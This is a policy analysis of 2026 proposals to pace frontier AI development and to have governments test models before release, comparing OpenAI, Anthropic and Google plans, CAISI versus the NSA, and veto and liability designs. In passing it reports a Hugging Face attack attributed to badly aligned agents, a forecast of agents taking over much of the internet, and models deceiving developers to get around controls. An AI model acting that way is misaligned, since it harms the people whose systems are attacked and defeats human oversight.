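The signatories want tools for slowing AI development but leave open when to use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and Fortune (2026) describes the tools as being for use "if it ever becomes necessary". People who disagree about the urgency could therefore sign it. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and must coordinate to slow it. Another signatory warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.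 OpenAI's official response was milder than Gao's. The company said it believed that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Altman sounded more open to slowing development on 29 July. He told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow down, and that OpenAI had helped word the statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So the company was pursuing both remedies that week, though its newsletter mentioned only one.

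Support for slowing down grew over the following weeks. In a letter of 4 September posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws said that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe. This is striking because they had already shown that legislatures can pass frontier safety laws. By 9 September OpenAI had also moved towards this view. Lehane (2026) wrote for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress".

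Later that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called outright for developers to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He based this forecast on his own judgement rather than on a measurement.

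Amodei had thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models, in his view, show a great deal about how AI goes wrong, so researchers could now use an extra year or two well. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this immediately.
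- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Amodei describes a different gap from OpenAI's. He wants safety research to catch up with capabilities, and much of that research happens inside the companies. If they slowed down for a year and Congress did nothing, his gap might shrink while OpenAI's stayed open, because someone would still have to write the rules. Amodei does expect the delay to benefit public debate.

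Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry should pace frontier development. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was also supportive, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would work like a longer version of the 30-day review, giving outsiders more time to prepare while the models inside the companies improved as fast as before.

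In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation. Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a speed limit. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Unlike a review before release, the wait could lengthen the doubling time, because it would delay the work that Amodei believes is causing the acceleration. How much it would help depends on how much of the acceleration comes from the newest models, which people outside the companies can't easily tell.

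Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If capability doubles every four months, that is about a third of a doubling. One delay of this size does little to narrow the gap between governance and innovation, though it is more than most competitors have publicly sacrificed. The strategy behind it is to stay at the front so that other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that this also encourages them to race. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

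### The administration's objection to slowing down

Trump rejected the idea within days of Amodei's September essay. He dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" on 14 September, according to ABC News, while Vice President JD Vance expressed caution and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump's reason as "whoever wins AI wins". On that view, even a short slowdown is dangerous because it might give China enough time to take the lead.

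This is a serious objection to a slowdown by American companies alone, and Amodei's own figures support it. He would like an extra year or two, but he puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so a slowdown that long would use up the whole lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his answer. He supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs without permission.

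These measures make China less likely to cooperate. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei's plan depends on China being either held back or willing to join, and working toward one makes the other harder.

The administration's position also has a weakness, because it assumes that the first country to build advanced AI will be able to control it. The people asking for a slower pace doubt this, and several of them run the companies that would have to control it. If they are right, it is unclear what the United States would gain by building such a system before China.

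In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline would not itself slow AI development, but the two governments would need some way to communicate before either could start to believe that both were slowing down.

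## What developers want from government testing

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page blueprint for a federal law, set out the company's demands in detail eight weeks before its July newsletter. It is dated 2 June, the same date as the official text of the June order. Under the blueprint, Congress would base the federal law on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the new law would replace state rules on the same risks. CAISI would become the main federal tester, and agencies across the government would invest in defences against AI-assisted attacks.

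Many of the demands lack the numbers and definitions that a law would need. OpenAI says it is offering guiding principles and expects others to help work out the details. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) examines what each provision of the blueprint would take to implement. Khan also points out more often than other critics how a provision would help OpenAI.

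### Which models the government would test

OpenAI wants to limit mandatory testing to "the most capable frontier models", but it doesn't define them by capability, computing power or company size. It says a narrow scope would spare startups and researchers burdens meant for the most serious risks. Khan finds this defensible but also convenient. OpenAI's blueprint covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up AI research. It leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses, which impose continuing costs on any company that sells AI products.

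Khan also compares the evaluations and audits to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it becomes able to compete with the largest developers. How much these requirements would protect OpenAI from competition depends on where Congress puts the threshold and who pays for compliance, and the blueprint leaves both undecided.

CAISI would need to build its staff and expertise before testing became mandatory. After that, developers would have to submit their most capable models before public release. CAISI would test the models' capabilities and safeguards, judge the risk of the system as customers would use it, and recommend changes, but it could not block the release. A later version would need another evaluation only if it crossed a stated threshold, so a company that updates its model every few weeks wouldn't have to repeat the process each time.

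The developer would also have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. This is the most demanding part of the proposal for OpenAI. Altman's remarks about the review of GPT-6 Astra in September included neither the findings nor any changes the company made, both of which OpenAI's own blueprint would have required it to disclose.

Government testing would give the public a check on dangerous capabilities before release, and it could also bring OpenAI customers. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that large companies already favour suppliers that can demonstrate disciplined testing, and that even a voluntary federal review could move business toward them. Khan is concerned that the proposal to keep unevaluated models out of federal agencies could leave the government buying from a short list of established companies.

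### Criteria and deadlines

The demand for clear criteria comes mainly from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. He spoke to reporters the day after the blueprint's date. According to Simple News Channel, a blog that reposts political news, he was worried about the classified benchmark and asked whether officials could "establish some criteria" for the capability threshold.

By July, developers were going through government tests while the framework was still unfinished. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the experience had shown the need for a "consistent and repeatable approach". With published criteria, a company could estimate early in development whether a model would need review and plan its launch accordingly. It could also check that officials were treating its competitors the same way.

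The complaint also comes from outside the industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group that wants stronger rules for developers, claimed in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

OpenAI also wants Congress to set a deadline for each evaluation, though it doesn't propose a number of days. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty before testing was finished.

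A deadline would get new models to network defenders sooner, which is the benefit OpenAI emphasises. It would also give the company a launch date that officials couldn't keep postponing. thezvi, who broadly welcomed the blueprint, thinks an evaluation with a time limit and no automatic power to block would help developers.

Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests either giving the office enough money to keep up or allowing a limited extension when it falls behind. The extension seems the better default, since it would add only a short delay and still prevent an open-ended one. It would also remove the incentive for developers to want the testing office short of money, which under OpenAI's version lets them release models sooner.

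### Secrets, incidents and outside audits

OpenAI would require companies to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and their own staff. It would also let companies remove security details, trade secrets and proprietary information from their public safety reports. Some redaction is necessary, because a full account of how a model got past a bank's defences could help the next attacker. But a company could use the same exception to hide an embarrassing test result from customers and competitors.

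Khan points out that a developer would write its own safety framework, report on how well it had followed that framework, and decide what to leave out of the report. The annual audit wouldn't check the omissions. Khan proposes that the developer file a complete, confidential version with a regulator. In a framework for government published in the same month as OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic (2026) proposes that an outside evaluator read the unredacted report and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. That would give readers some protection even if the regulator gave the report little attention.

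OpenAI's proposal on incidents covers dangerous behaviour by "deployed models" and unauthorised access to sensitive weights. The break-in at Hugging Face the following month didn't involve a release, so a company could argue that a law with this wording wouldn't require it to report such an incident. In a second blueprint, which draws on the break-in, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, and the companies that host and run their models, to secure the systems they control.

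The June blueprint also doesn't specify how quickly a company must report an incident or to whom. Anthropic proposes that companies report to a designated agency within 15 days of discovering an incident. Its list of incidents includes the theft of model weights and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

Even with a deadline, lawmakers would have to define a reportable incident. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and that the government still had no settled definition four years later. Openly published weights make reporting harder because the developer can't see what happens on other people's computers. Incident reports would benefit the public because other developers could avoid the same failure. OpenAI seems to gain little commercially beyond the convenience of one federal duty in place of several state ones.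 Khan treats the weak definition as a drafting problem rather than a favour to the company.

The proposal for outside audits would create more business for private assessors. Each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed the safety rules and its own framework. Organisations certified by CAISI would also carry out periodic technical assessments of the most capable developers, covering security, monitoring and the powerful models that companies use internally, including some they haven't released.

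The developer would choose and pay its annual auditor, although OpenAI presents these audits as independent scrutiny. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) identifies the same conflict of interest in plans for an industry-funded evaluation body. It compares the plans to credit-rating agencies being paid by the companies whose securities they rated, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and, in high-stakes cases, assigning highly rated ones to developers at random. OpenAI's blueprint includes government grants for new assessment organisations, but no comparable way to stop a company from looking for the most lenient auditor.

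Khan doubts that the country needs a private auditing industry for this work. Governments usually turn to private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to do themselves, and Khan counts only about five frontier developers. Government assessors might also be quicker to organise and easier to keep independent. A draft House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would instead have CAISI license independent auditors. It would give the office $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

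OpenAI also asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can share information about threats, incidents and testing methods. Khan reads this as a request for protection from antitrust law. Companies already have such protection when they exchange technical warnings about cyberattacks, and extending it to AI threats makes sense. But Khan worries that competitors could use the wider exchange of methods and best practices to coordinate on when to release models and which capabilities trigger extra precautions. That could weaken competition and make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

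### Measuring AI-driven AI research

OpenAI wants CAISI to make measuring "recursive self-improvement" an urgent priority. The company uses the term for AI that speeds up the development of AI, and says it already sees early signs of this. Under its proposal, CAISI would develop the measurement methods with developers, academic researchers, security agencies and foreign partners. Developers would share their own measurements, and certified assessors would check them periodically.

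The public case for this is strong, because officials who don't know how much AI is accelerating research can't make a sensible decision about whether to slow it down or require more safeguards. But as OpenAI acknowledges, policymakers have no reliable way to measure the acceleration yet. The share of a company's code that AI writes is easy to count, for example, but it could rise to 90% without research going much faster if people still had to choose the experiments and interpret the results. To measure the acceleration directly, assessors would have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI.

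Khan considers this the most durable source of industry influence in the blueprint, "more durable than the statute". Developers would help design the measure and provide the data for it, and the measure would help determine what counts as dangerous. A neutrally worded law could therefore still reflect the companies' preferences. But CAISI can hardly measure research inside a company without that company's help, and Khan accepts that some industry input is unavoidable. As safeguards, Khan proposes published methods, independent checks and final control by the public agency.

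### CAISI or the National Security Agency

The June order let the NSA's director decide which models are covered and didn't mention CAISI. OpenAI wanted CAISI to lead. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that Altman still wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and that the company planned to press Trump to hand the evaluations to CAISI.

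Lehane's case for CAISI was mostly practical. He said it could already do sophisticated testing and had developed relationships with OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies. Simple News Channel adds that the NSA had no such relationships.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who complained in June about the lack of a standard for release, said in a comment that thezvi reproduces that the way to keep testing from becoming a licensing system was to have a civilian agency do it in "primarily non-classified ways". A company that can't check its model against a secret benchmark will probably ask officials before releasing it, which in practice is close to asking for permission.

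OpenAI was less opposed to secrecy than Ball. In its blueprint, it asked for CAISI to have access to classified computers and for security agencies to supply CAISI with staff and data. It didn't ask for testing to be mostly unclassified. So OpenAI and the White House both wanted intelligence agencies involved, but disagreed about which agency should be in charge.

One argument for having the NSA test models is that it knows how skilled attackers work. Testers need that knowledge to judge whether a model could break into a well-defended network, and much of the government's information about such attackers is classified. Another argument is that the findings are sensitive and need protection. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, come from the two sides of this dispute. With Duffy, they warn that a body with early access to every developer's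 models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. An intelligence agency has more experience protecting such material than a small office in the Commerce Department.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, some officials had reportedly wanted the traditional security agencies to handle the national security side of AI. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that Anthropic's preview of Mythos may have made those agencies more interested in the debate and given them a greater say in it. Reed, the Semafor columnist who largely accepts the framework's secrecy, concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods, and that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence in the government's testing.

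A civilian agency isn't necessarily more open. The Center for AI Safety says officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations days after Trump signed the order. CAISI still published its joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the instruction may have had exceptions or been dropped. Even so, OpenAI's plan for public findings would be more secure if Congress wrote it into law instead of leaving publication to the agency.

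The NSA is a reasonable choice for the order's benchmark, which measures only cyber capabilities. It is a much less obvious choice for the blueprint's wider list of risks, because intercepting communications doesn't prepare an agency to judge whether a model could help make a pathogen or take over AI research. Nguyen and colleagues propose a division of labour that would answer most of the objections on both sides. A small, security-cleared group within the intelligence community would use its knowledge of threats to improve the tests but wouldn't write them. The public would get ratings, the developer would get detailed findings, and the government would keep the most dangerous details classified.

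OpenAI also has commercial reasons to prefer CAISI. It already works with the office, and under the blueprint it would help develop the office's methods. Khan warns that if CAISI relied on standards set by industry, it would give those standards the credibility of a government judgement. CAISI would also have to recruit from the companies it tests, because few other people know how to do the work. Khan wants rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period between jobs, but the blueprint includes neither.

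Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. White House officials had reportedly been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government.

By mid-July OpenAI was less definite about who should do the testing. Lehane still wanted a stronger CAISI, but he wrote that Congress should consider carefully how CAISI would work with the rest of government and what role it should have in testing. OpenAI was discussing the unfinished framework with the administration at the time, which may explain the softer wording.

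### How the developers' proposals compare

Anthropic and Google also published proposals for federal policy in June. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) recommends an industry-funded regulator supervised by a federal agency. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put forward his own plan for a standards body, which he hoped would be working by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The last row of the table shows what Microsoft and xAI have agreed to rather than what they want from Congress.

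| Developer | Tester | Timing | Scope | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | CAISI, plus assessors it certifies | Before public release, within a legal deadline | The most capable models, not further defined | Mandatory test, advisory result |
| Anthropic | The developer and an independent evaluator, possibly a government agency later | Risk reports at least every six months, plus a report with each major release | Developers above set levels of computing power and of revenue or research spending | Mandatory, with options for blocking deployment |
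| Google | Independent auditors, overseen by an industry-funded regulator | Yearly audits, plus a declaration before each materially new model | Models above a set level of computing power, until a capability test replaces it | Voluntary audits at first, with binding standards possible later |
| Demis Hassabis | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | Up to 30 days before release | Frontier models | Voluntary at first, later required for release in the US |
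| Microsoft and xAI | CAISI | Before and after release | National security risks | Voluntary agreement |

Of the three companies with full proposals, only OpenAI gives CAISI the central role. Anthropic would start with private evaluators because the government can't yet do all the work, but says a government agency would ideally be able to do it. Google wants a separate regulatory organisation that can pay market salaries and change its rules quickly. This organisation would work alongside the programmes that give security agencies early access to models, so Google, unlike OpenAI, doesn't ask the White House to change its choice of tester in the June order.

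The proposals also differ on which dangers to test for. OpenAI and Anthropic both include loss of control and AI-driven research. Google's first benchmarks would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those benchmarks would be easier to put into practice because testers have more experience with those risks, but a model that was very good at improving other models might pass with little scrutiny.

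Anthropic gives the most precise definition of who would be covered. The rules would apply to developers that trained models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and also either had over $500 million in annual AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company below both financial thresholds would be exempt, however capable its model. This spares smaller companies the cost of compliance but could miss one that makes a dangerous model cheaply. Google's initial threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times as high, with no test of company size. Google regards any compute threshold as a crude placeholder, and Anthropic also expects that a capability threshold may become necessary.

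On enforcement, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says Amodei wants a federal agency that could block releases "from Day 1". Anthropic's framework, by contrast, says policymakers could begin with a lighter approach, though there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous releases. It offers several options, including one that would require the agency to go to court.

Google's version is gentler on developers. Companies could respond to an auditor's findings and plan corrections before the report became final, and the final report would go to the regulator confidentially. Google says confidentiality would protect against misuse of security findings and loss of intellectual property, but it would also keep bad results out of the news. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, a post introducing the paper, Walker (2026) called the audits "voluntary". *Google's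 AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*, a critique in Tech Policy Press, argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem as well as recommending rules for it.

Hassabis goes further than the Google paper on release. SiliconANGLE quotes him as writing that frontier models "would be required to pass" the standards body's tests before deployment in the United States, once the body had shown that the tests worked. OpenAI has not gone that far. Lehane told reporters in June that it was too early to discuss requiring government permission for a release, and that a sound evaluation system had to come first.

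Microsoft says it accepted government tests because they will help it find risks to its Copilot products early, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to the Romanian news site Mediafax's *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare*. Finding them early would benefit its customers and save the company expensive repairs. Tom's Hardware reported that with the May agreements, every major American frontier developer was taking part in voluntary testing before release. That is true only if Meta and Amazon, which weren't among the five companies with agreements, aren't counted as major frontier developers.

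## Testing a model versus approving its release

A tester examines a model, reports what it found and may recommend changes, while an approver can legally forbid the release. The same office could do either job with the same staff and the same tests, so a description of the tests isn't enough to tell which job it has. The office is an approver if a developer would break the law by releasing a model over its objection.

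Government approval can take the form of a licence, which the developer must have before releasing the model, or a power to block, which lets the developer release the model unless the government forbids it. If officials do nothing, only the licence requirement keeps the model off the market.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, does not distinguish testing from approval. Fortune (2026) reports that he complained any regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", after the American state offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He expects models to wait in line for testing and approval while China's developers face no such constraint. But a queue can form wherever a developer has to wait for an agency to finish, including under OpenAI's plan, which would require tests but not approval. Setting the agency a deadline would shorten the wait with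 or without an approval requirement.

### Powers short of approval

A government that wants more than an advisory role can require every developer to submit its best models for testing without requiring a licence to release them, so the developer still makes the release decision. It can also require publication of the results, which lets customers, investors and insurers react to bad ones. How much this restrains a developer depends on whether these groups understand the findings and can take their business elsewhere.

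A waiting period delays a model's release, or a particular use of the model, for a fixed time regardless of test results. Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous, so the rule is easy to enforce, but it also delays harmless models.

The government can also refuse to buy models that testers haven't cleared. Other customers can still buy them, so the pressure on a developer depends on how much it earns from federal contracts.

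An order to correct a fault comes closest to approval. Officials might tell a developer to stop its model from writing a certain kind of attack code before release, and let the developer decide how. This takes the developer some time if a fix exists, but if nobody knows how to fix the fault, the order effectively bans the release.

### OpenAI's case for a tester without a veto

OpenAI's June blueprint combines required testing, publication and a limit on government purchasing. It gives CAISI no power to approve or block a release, and developers would "remain responsible for deployment decisions".

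The blueprint, which Khan reproduces in full, gives several reasons. OpenAI wants many kinds of expert to examine a model "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper", so companies could still share models with outside researchers before or during CAISI's review. It also wants to protect iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models in small steps and learning from how people use them. And it thinks CAISI should take on new responsibilities gradually, as it gets the staff, money and legal authority for them.

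The argument about gatekeepers is weaker than it looks, because many experts could test a model and advise one agency, which would then decide. The blueprint's own proposal to retest a new version only when it crosses a stated threshold mostly answers the worry about iterative deployment. The argument about capacity is much better, because a developer can ignore bad advice from an inexperienced office, while a mistaken veto could keep a useful model from hospitals and network defenders for months. But this is an argument for waiting to give CAISI a veto until it is competent. The blueprint says the office should be able to take on new responsibilities later, but doesn't say whether approval might be one of them.

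Leaving release decisions to companies is also in some tension with the blueprint's preamble, in which OpenAI says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards for AI. OpenAI could reply that Congress would write the rules and companies would apply them, as happens in most industries. But the company would still make the final decision on whether to release a model that government testers considered dangerous.

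Dean Ball's case for civilian, mostly unclassified testing also supports OpenAI's position. In the comment that thezvi reproduces, he warned that the classified process in Trump's order could become a "de facto mandatory permitting/licensing system". A company that disagrees with a result can repeat a public test, look for mistakes in it and explain its objections to customers, but it can't do any of this if it can't see the test.

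This protects developers from officials who bluff, but it protects them less when a test result is alarming. thezvi expects that if a test came back "flashing red", the president and the security agencies would act with or without specific authority, and the major developers would go along. In June, the US government barred foreign users from two of Anthropic's models even though it had no power to approve releases.

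thezvi finds this fairly reassuring, since it means that OpenAI's version could still stop a very dangerous release. Developers have less reason to be reassured. An informal block has no deadline, written standard or right of appeal. A law that gave officials a narrow power to block, and set out how they had to use it, might actually leave a company freer than a law that gave them none and left them to improvise.

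### The reply from the Institute for Security and Technology

In a markup for the institute, Khan calls the mandatory evaluation the "operational heart" of the blueprint, and the place where "mandatory" becomes "closer to 'advisory'". Khan argues that without the power to withhold permission, CAISI would be a well-funded red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure requirement.

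The developer would still have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response before release, and it could be liable for severe harm after release. Khan thinks this combination is workable for most of the blueprint. It fails for the worst risks, because the developer could publish a warning and release the model anyway, and a lawsuit wouldn't undo an attack with a biological weapon.

Liability matters here because a developer and the public can want different things even when they agree on the evidence. Suppose holding a model back would cost its developer $100 million in lost sales, and releasing it would cause $1 billion in damage if the testers are right. Someone who counted both costs in full would hold the model back if the chance that the testers are right were above 10% (100 ÷ 1,000). A developer that expected to pay only a fifth of the damage, or $200 million, would hold it back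 only if that chance were above 50% (100 ÷ 200).

Full liability would bring the developer's figure down to 10% and have much of the effect of a veto, except where the damage exceeded what the company could pay. The blueprint is also vague about liability. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", or general exemptions from responsibility, but Khan points out that this doesn't establish how careful a developer must be, who could sue, or whether obeying the safety rules would count as a defence. The blueprint also ties liability to the severity of the harm, whereas liability usually depends on whether someone behaved negligently or recklessly.

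Khan does see a legitimate reason to withhold the veto, which is to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. The markup treats this as a real value and the loss of the only hard stop as "a real safety cost". According to the Institute for Security + Technology's introduction, the force of the evaluation depends on CAISI's capacity. A veto would probably need even more capacity, since a court could ask the agency to defend its findings.

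### What the purchasing rule would require

OpenAI's blueprint proposes a government purchasing rule that would keep frontier systems off government-owned computers and devices if they "have not undergone a recognized safety evaluation". The rule would require models to be evaluated but not to pass. Agencies would also have to refuse products that rely on unevaluated frontier models, though only in "sensitive government contexts".

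Both parts depend on whether an evaluation took place, so a model that did terribly would still qualify. OpenAI describes trusted evaluations as essential to ensuring that models used in government meet appropriate standards, so it presumably expects agencies to read the results. But the clause sets no standard and doesn't specify whose evaluations would count as recognised.

Under the rule, a model released because CAISI had not finished testing it by the blueprint's deadline would stay off federal systems unless it had some other recognised evaluation. A developer with large government contracts would therefore have a reason to help CAISI finish.

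Khan considers the purchasing rule one of the more enforceable parts of the blueprint because the government already has the authority to restrict what it buys. Congress could make the rule much stronger by requiring a particular test result.

### From block or deter to Amodei's five rules

Since June, Anthropic has wanted the government to have the power to "block or deter" dangerous releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed backing this power with civil penalties that are tied to a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Axios judged in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

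In October Anthropic confirmed that it had drafted a bill with a narrower power to block releases. According to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a release, and the model would have to pose an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) counts serious injuries toward the 50 as well. Politico obtained the confidential draft, but Anthropic hadn't published it when Neely wrote. He argued that a test a court can enforce is much more useful than voluntary principles, and that the bill's success would depend on details such as the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent".

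Amodei went further on 30 November, offering "an early outline" of a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five rules. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, has the fullest English summary, which agrees in substance with a neutral Japanese report, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

1. A developer assesses a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. It discloses serious incidents to the public, but may give sensitive material to evaluators or regulators without publishing it.
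2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test and audit the models. They look for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security dangers, and they check how well the company protects its weights and algorithmic secrets. The government can block a release, or block training or internal use, if the risk is unacceptable and officials follow a defined administrative process.
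3. Every frontier company admits independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. They could be government staff or come from licensed private organisations, much as supervisors examine banks from the inside.
4. A developer waits "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The responsible agency can make the wait much longer. There would probably be narrow exceptions for safety and security work.
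5. A qualified agency, for which Amodei suggests CAISI, sets capability thresholds and the safety and security requirements that go with them. It blocks the training or deployment of a model that is too capable for its protections, even when the danger isn't imminent.

Officials could stop a model under either rule, but the testing rule would require them to judge that its risk was unacceptable, while the threshold rule would let them cite what the model can do and the protection it lacks. For example, if a model could break into bank networks and its developer kept the weights on poorly secured servers, the agency could stop it without predicting who might steal them. The threshold rule is easier to apply than the "imminent" test in the October draft, and a company could more easily work out in advance whether it complied.

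Amodei's proposal would also let officials act earlier in development than OpenAI's blueprint, which requires an evaluation before public release. They could act while a model was still in training or in use only by the company's own staff, the stage at which the break-in at Hugging Face happened.

In his review of the essay, thezvi doubts that the rules would have much force. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and he says that Anthropic itself already has one framework to satisfy California's law and another for its own use. He also reports that companies aren't giving embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to hide intellectual property. He objects that the major developers already test their models and that failing the tests may have no consequences. This last objection seems less fair to Amodei, whose rule includes a power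 to block, though its strength would depend on what officials treat as unacceptable.

Hot Air worries about the opposite, that the rules would be strong and would serve Anthropic. It argues that the only people qualified to do the evaluations belong to an AI safety movement funded by Anthropic and its associates, so Amodei would in effect be placing friends inside his competitors. The article relies heavily on personal relationships and doesn't show that Anthropic controls the evaluators. But the shortage of qualified people is a real problem, and Khan also found that hardly any independent auditors exist. Government evaluators, which Amodei would allow, would address part of this objection, but not Hot Air's other complaint, that the law would bind only American companies.

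Some members of Congress think even the power to block a model's release is too little. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban such AI.

Amodei would keep liability alongside the new powers. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that AI companies should be liable for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", even if they obey the new rules. The reasonable care requirement provides a standard of conduct, which Khan found missing from OpenAI's blueprint.

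### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic is trying a voluntary version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Staff can still use the model for safety and security research if the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. According to Mynavi News, the pause is meant to give human researchers time to study the new model.

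Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the waiting period has begun. Mynavi News and the Greek site Infocom describe a trial that Anthropic still plans to run. Their accounts fit better with a wait that starts only when a new model is ready.

Reuters noted, in a report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, that the trial is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants in law. If a developer produced a new frontier model every 180 days and needed to use each one to start on the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by about 8%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by a third to a half. The real effects would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

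The voluntary wait also leaves every decision to Anthropic, including which models count as advancing the frontier, which research counts as safety work, and when to end the trial. Under the proposed law, an agency could extend the wait if something worrying emerged in the first weeks. The trial could still be a useful rehearsal because it may show how hard it is to separate research that makes models safer from research that makes them more capable.

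### A disagreement on day 20

Suppose a developer gives the government a model to test for 30 days and plans to release it on day 31. On day 20, testers with the safeguards switched off get the model to break into a simulated bank network in six of ten attempts. They call this a serious cyber capability. The developer disagrees because its classifiers would block the same requests in the version that customers use. Both could be right, since the testers measured the model without its safeguards and the developer measured it with them.

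The table shows how the dispute would go under each arrangement. OpenAI's and Amodei's proposals leave some details open, so the entries on appeals partly reflect how American law usually treats such decisions.

| Arrangement | Who decides on the release | Evidence that counts | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary test under the June order | The developer | Whatever officials share and the developer finds convincing | None needed, since officials can only advise |
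| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | CAISI's findings and the developer's published reply | None needed, though outsiders can criticise the decision |
| Government buys only cleared models | Each agency for its own use, the developer for other customers | The result against the standard for clearance | A challenge under ordinary purchasing rules |
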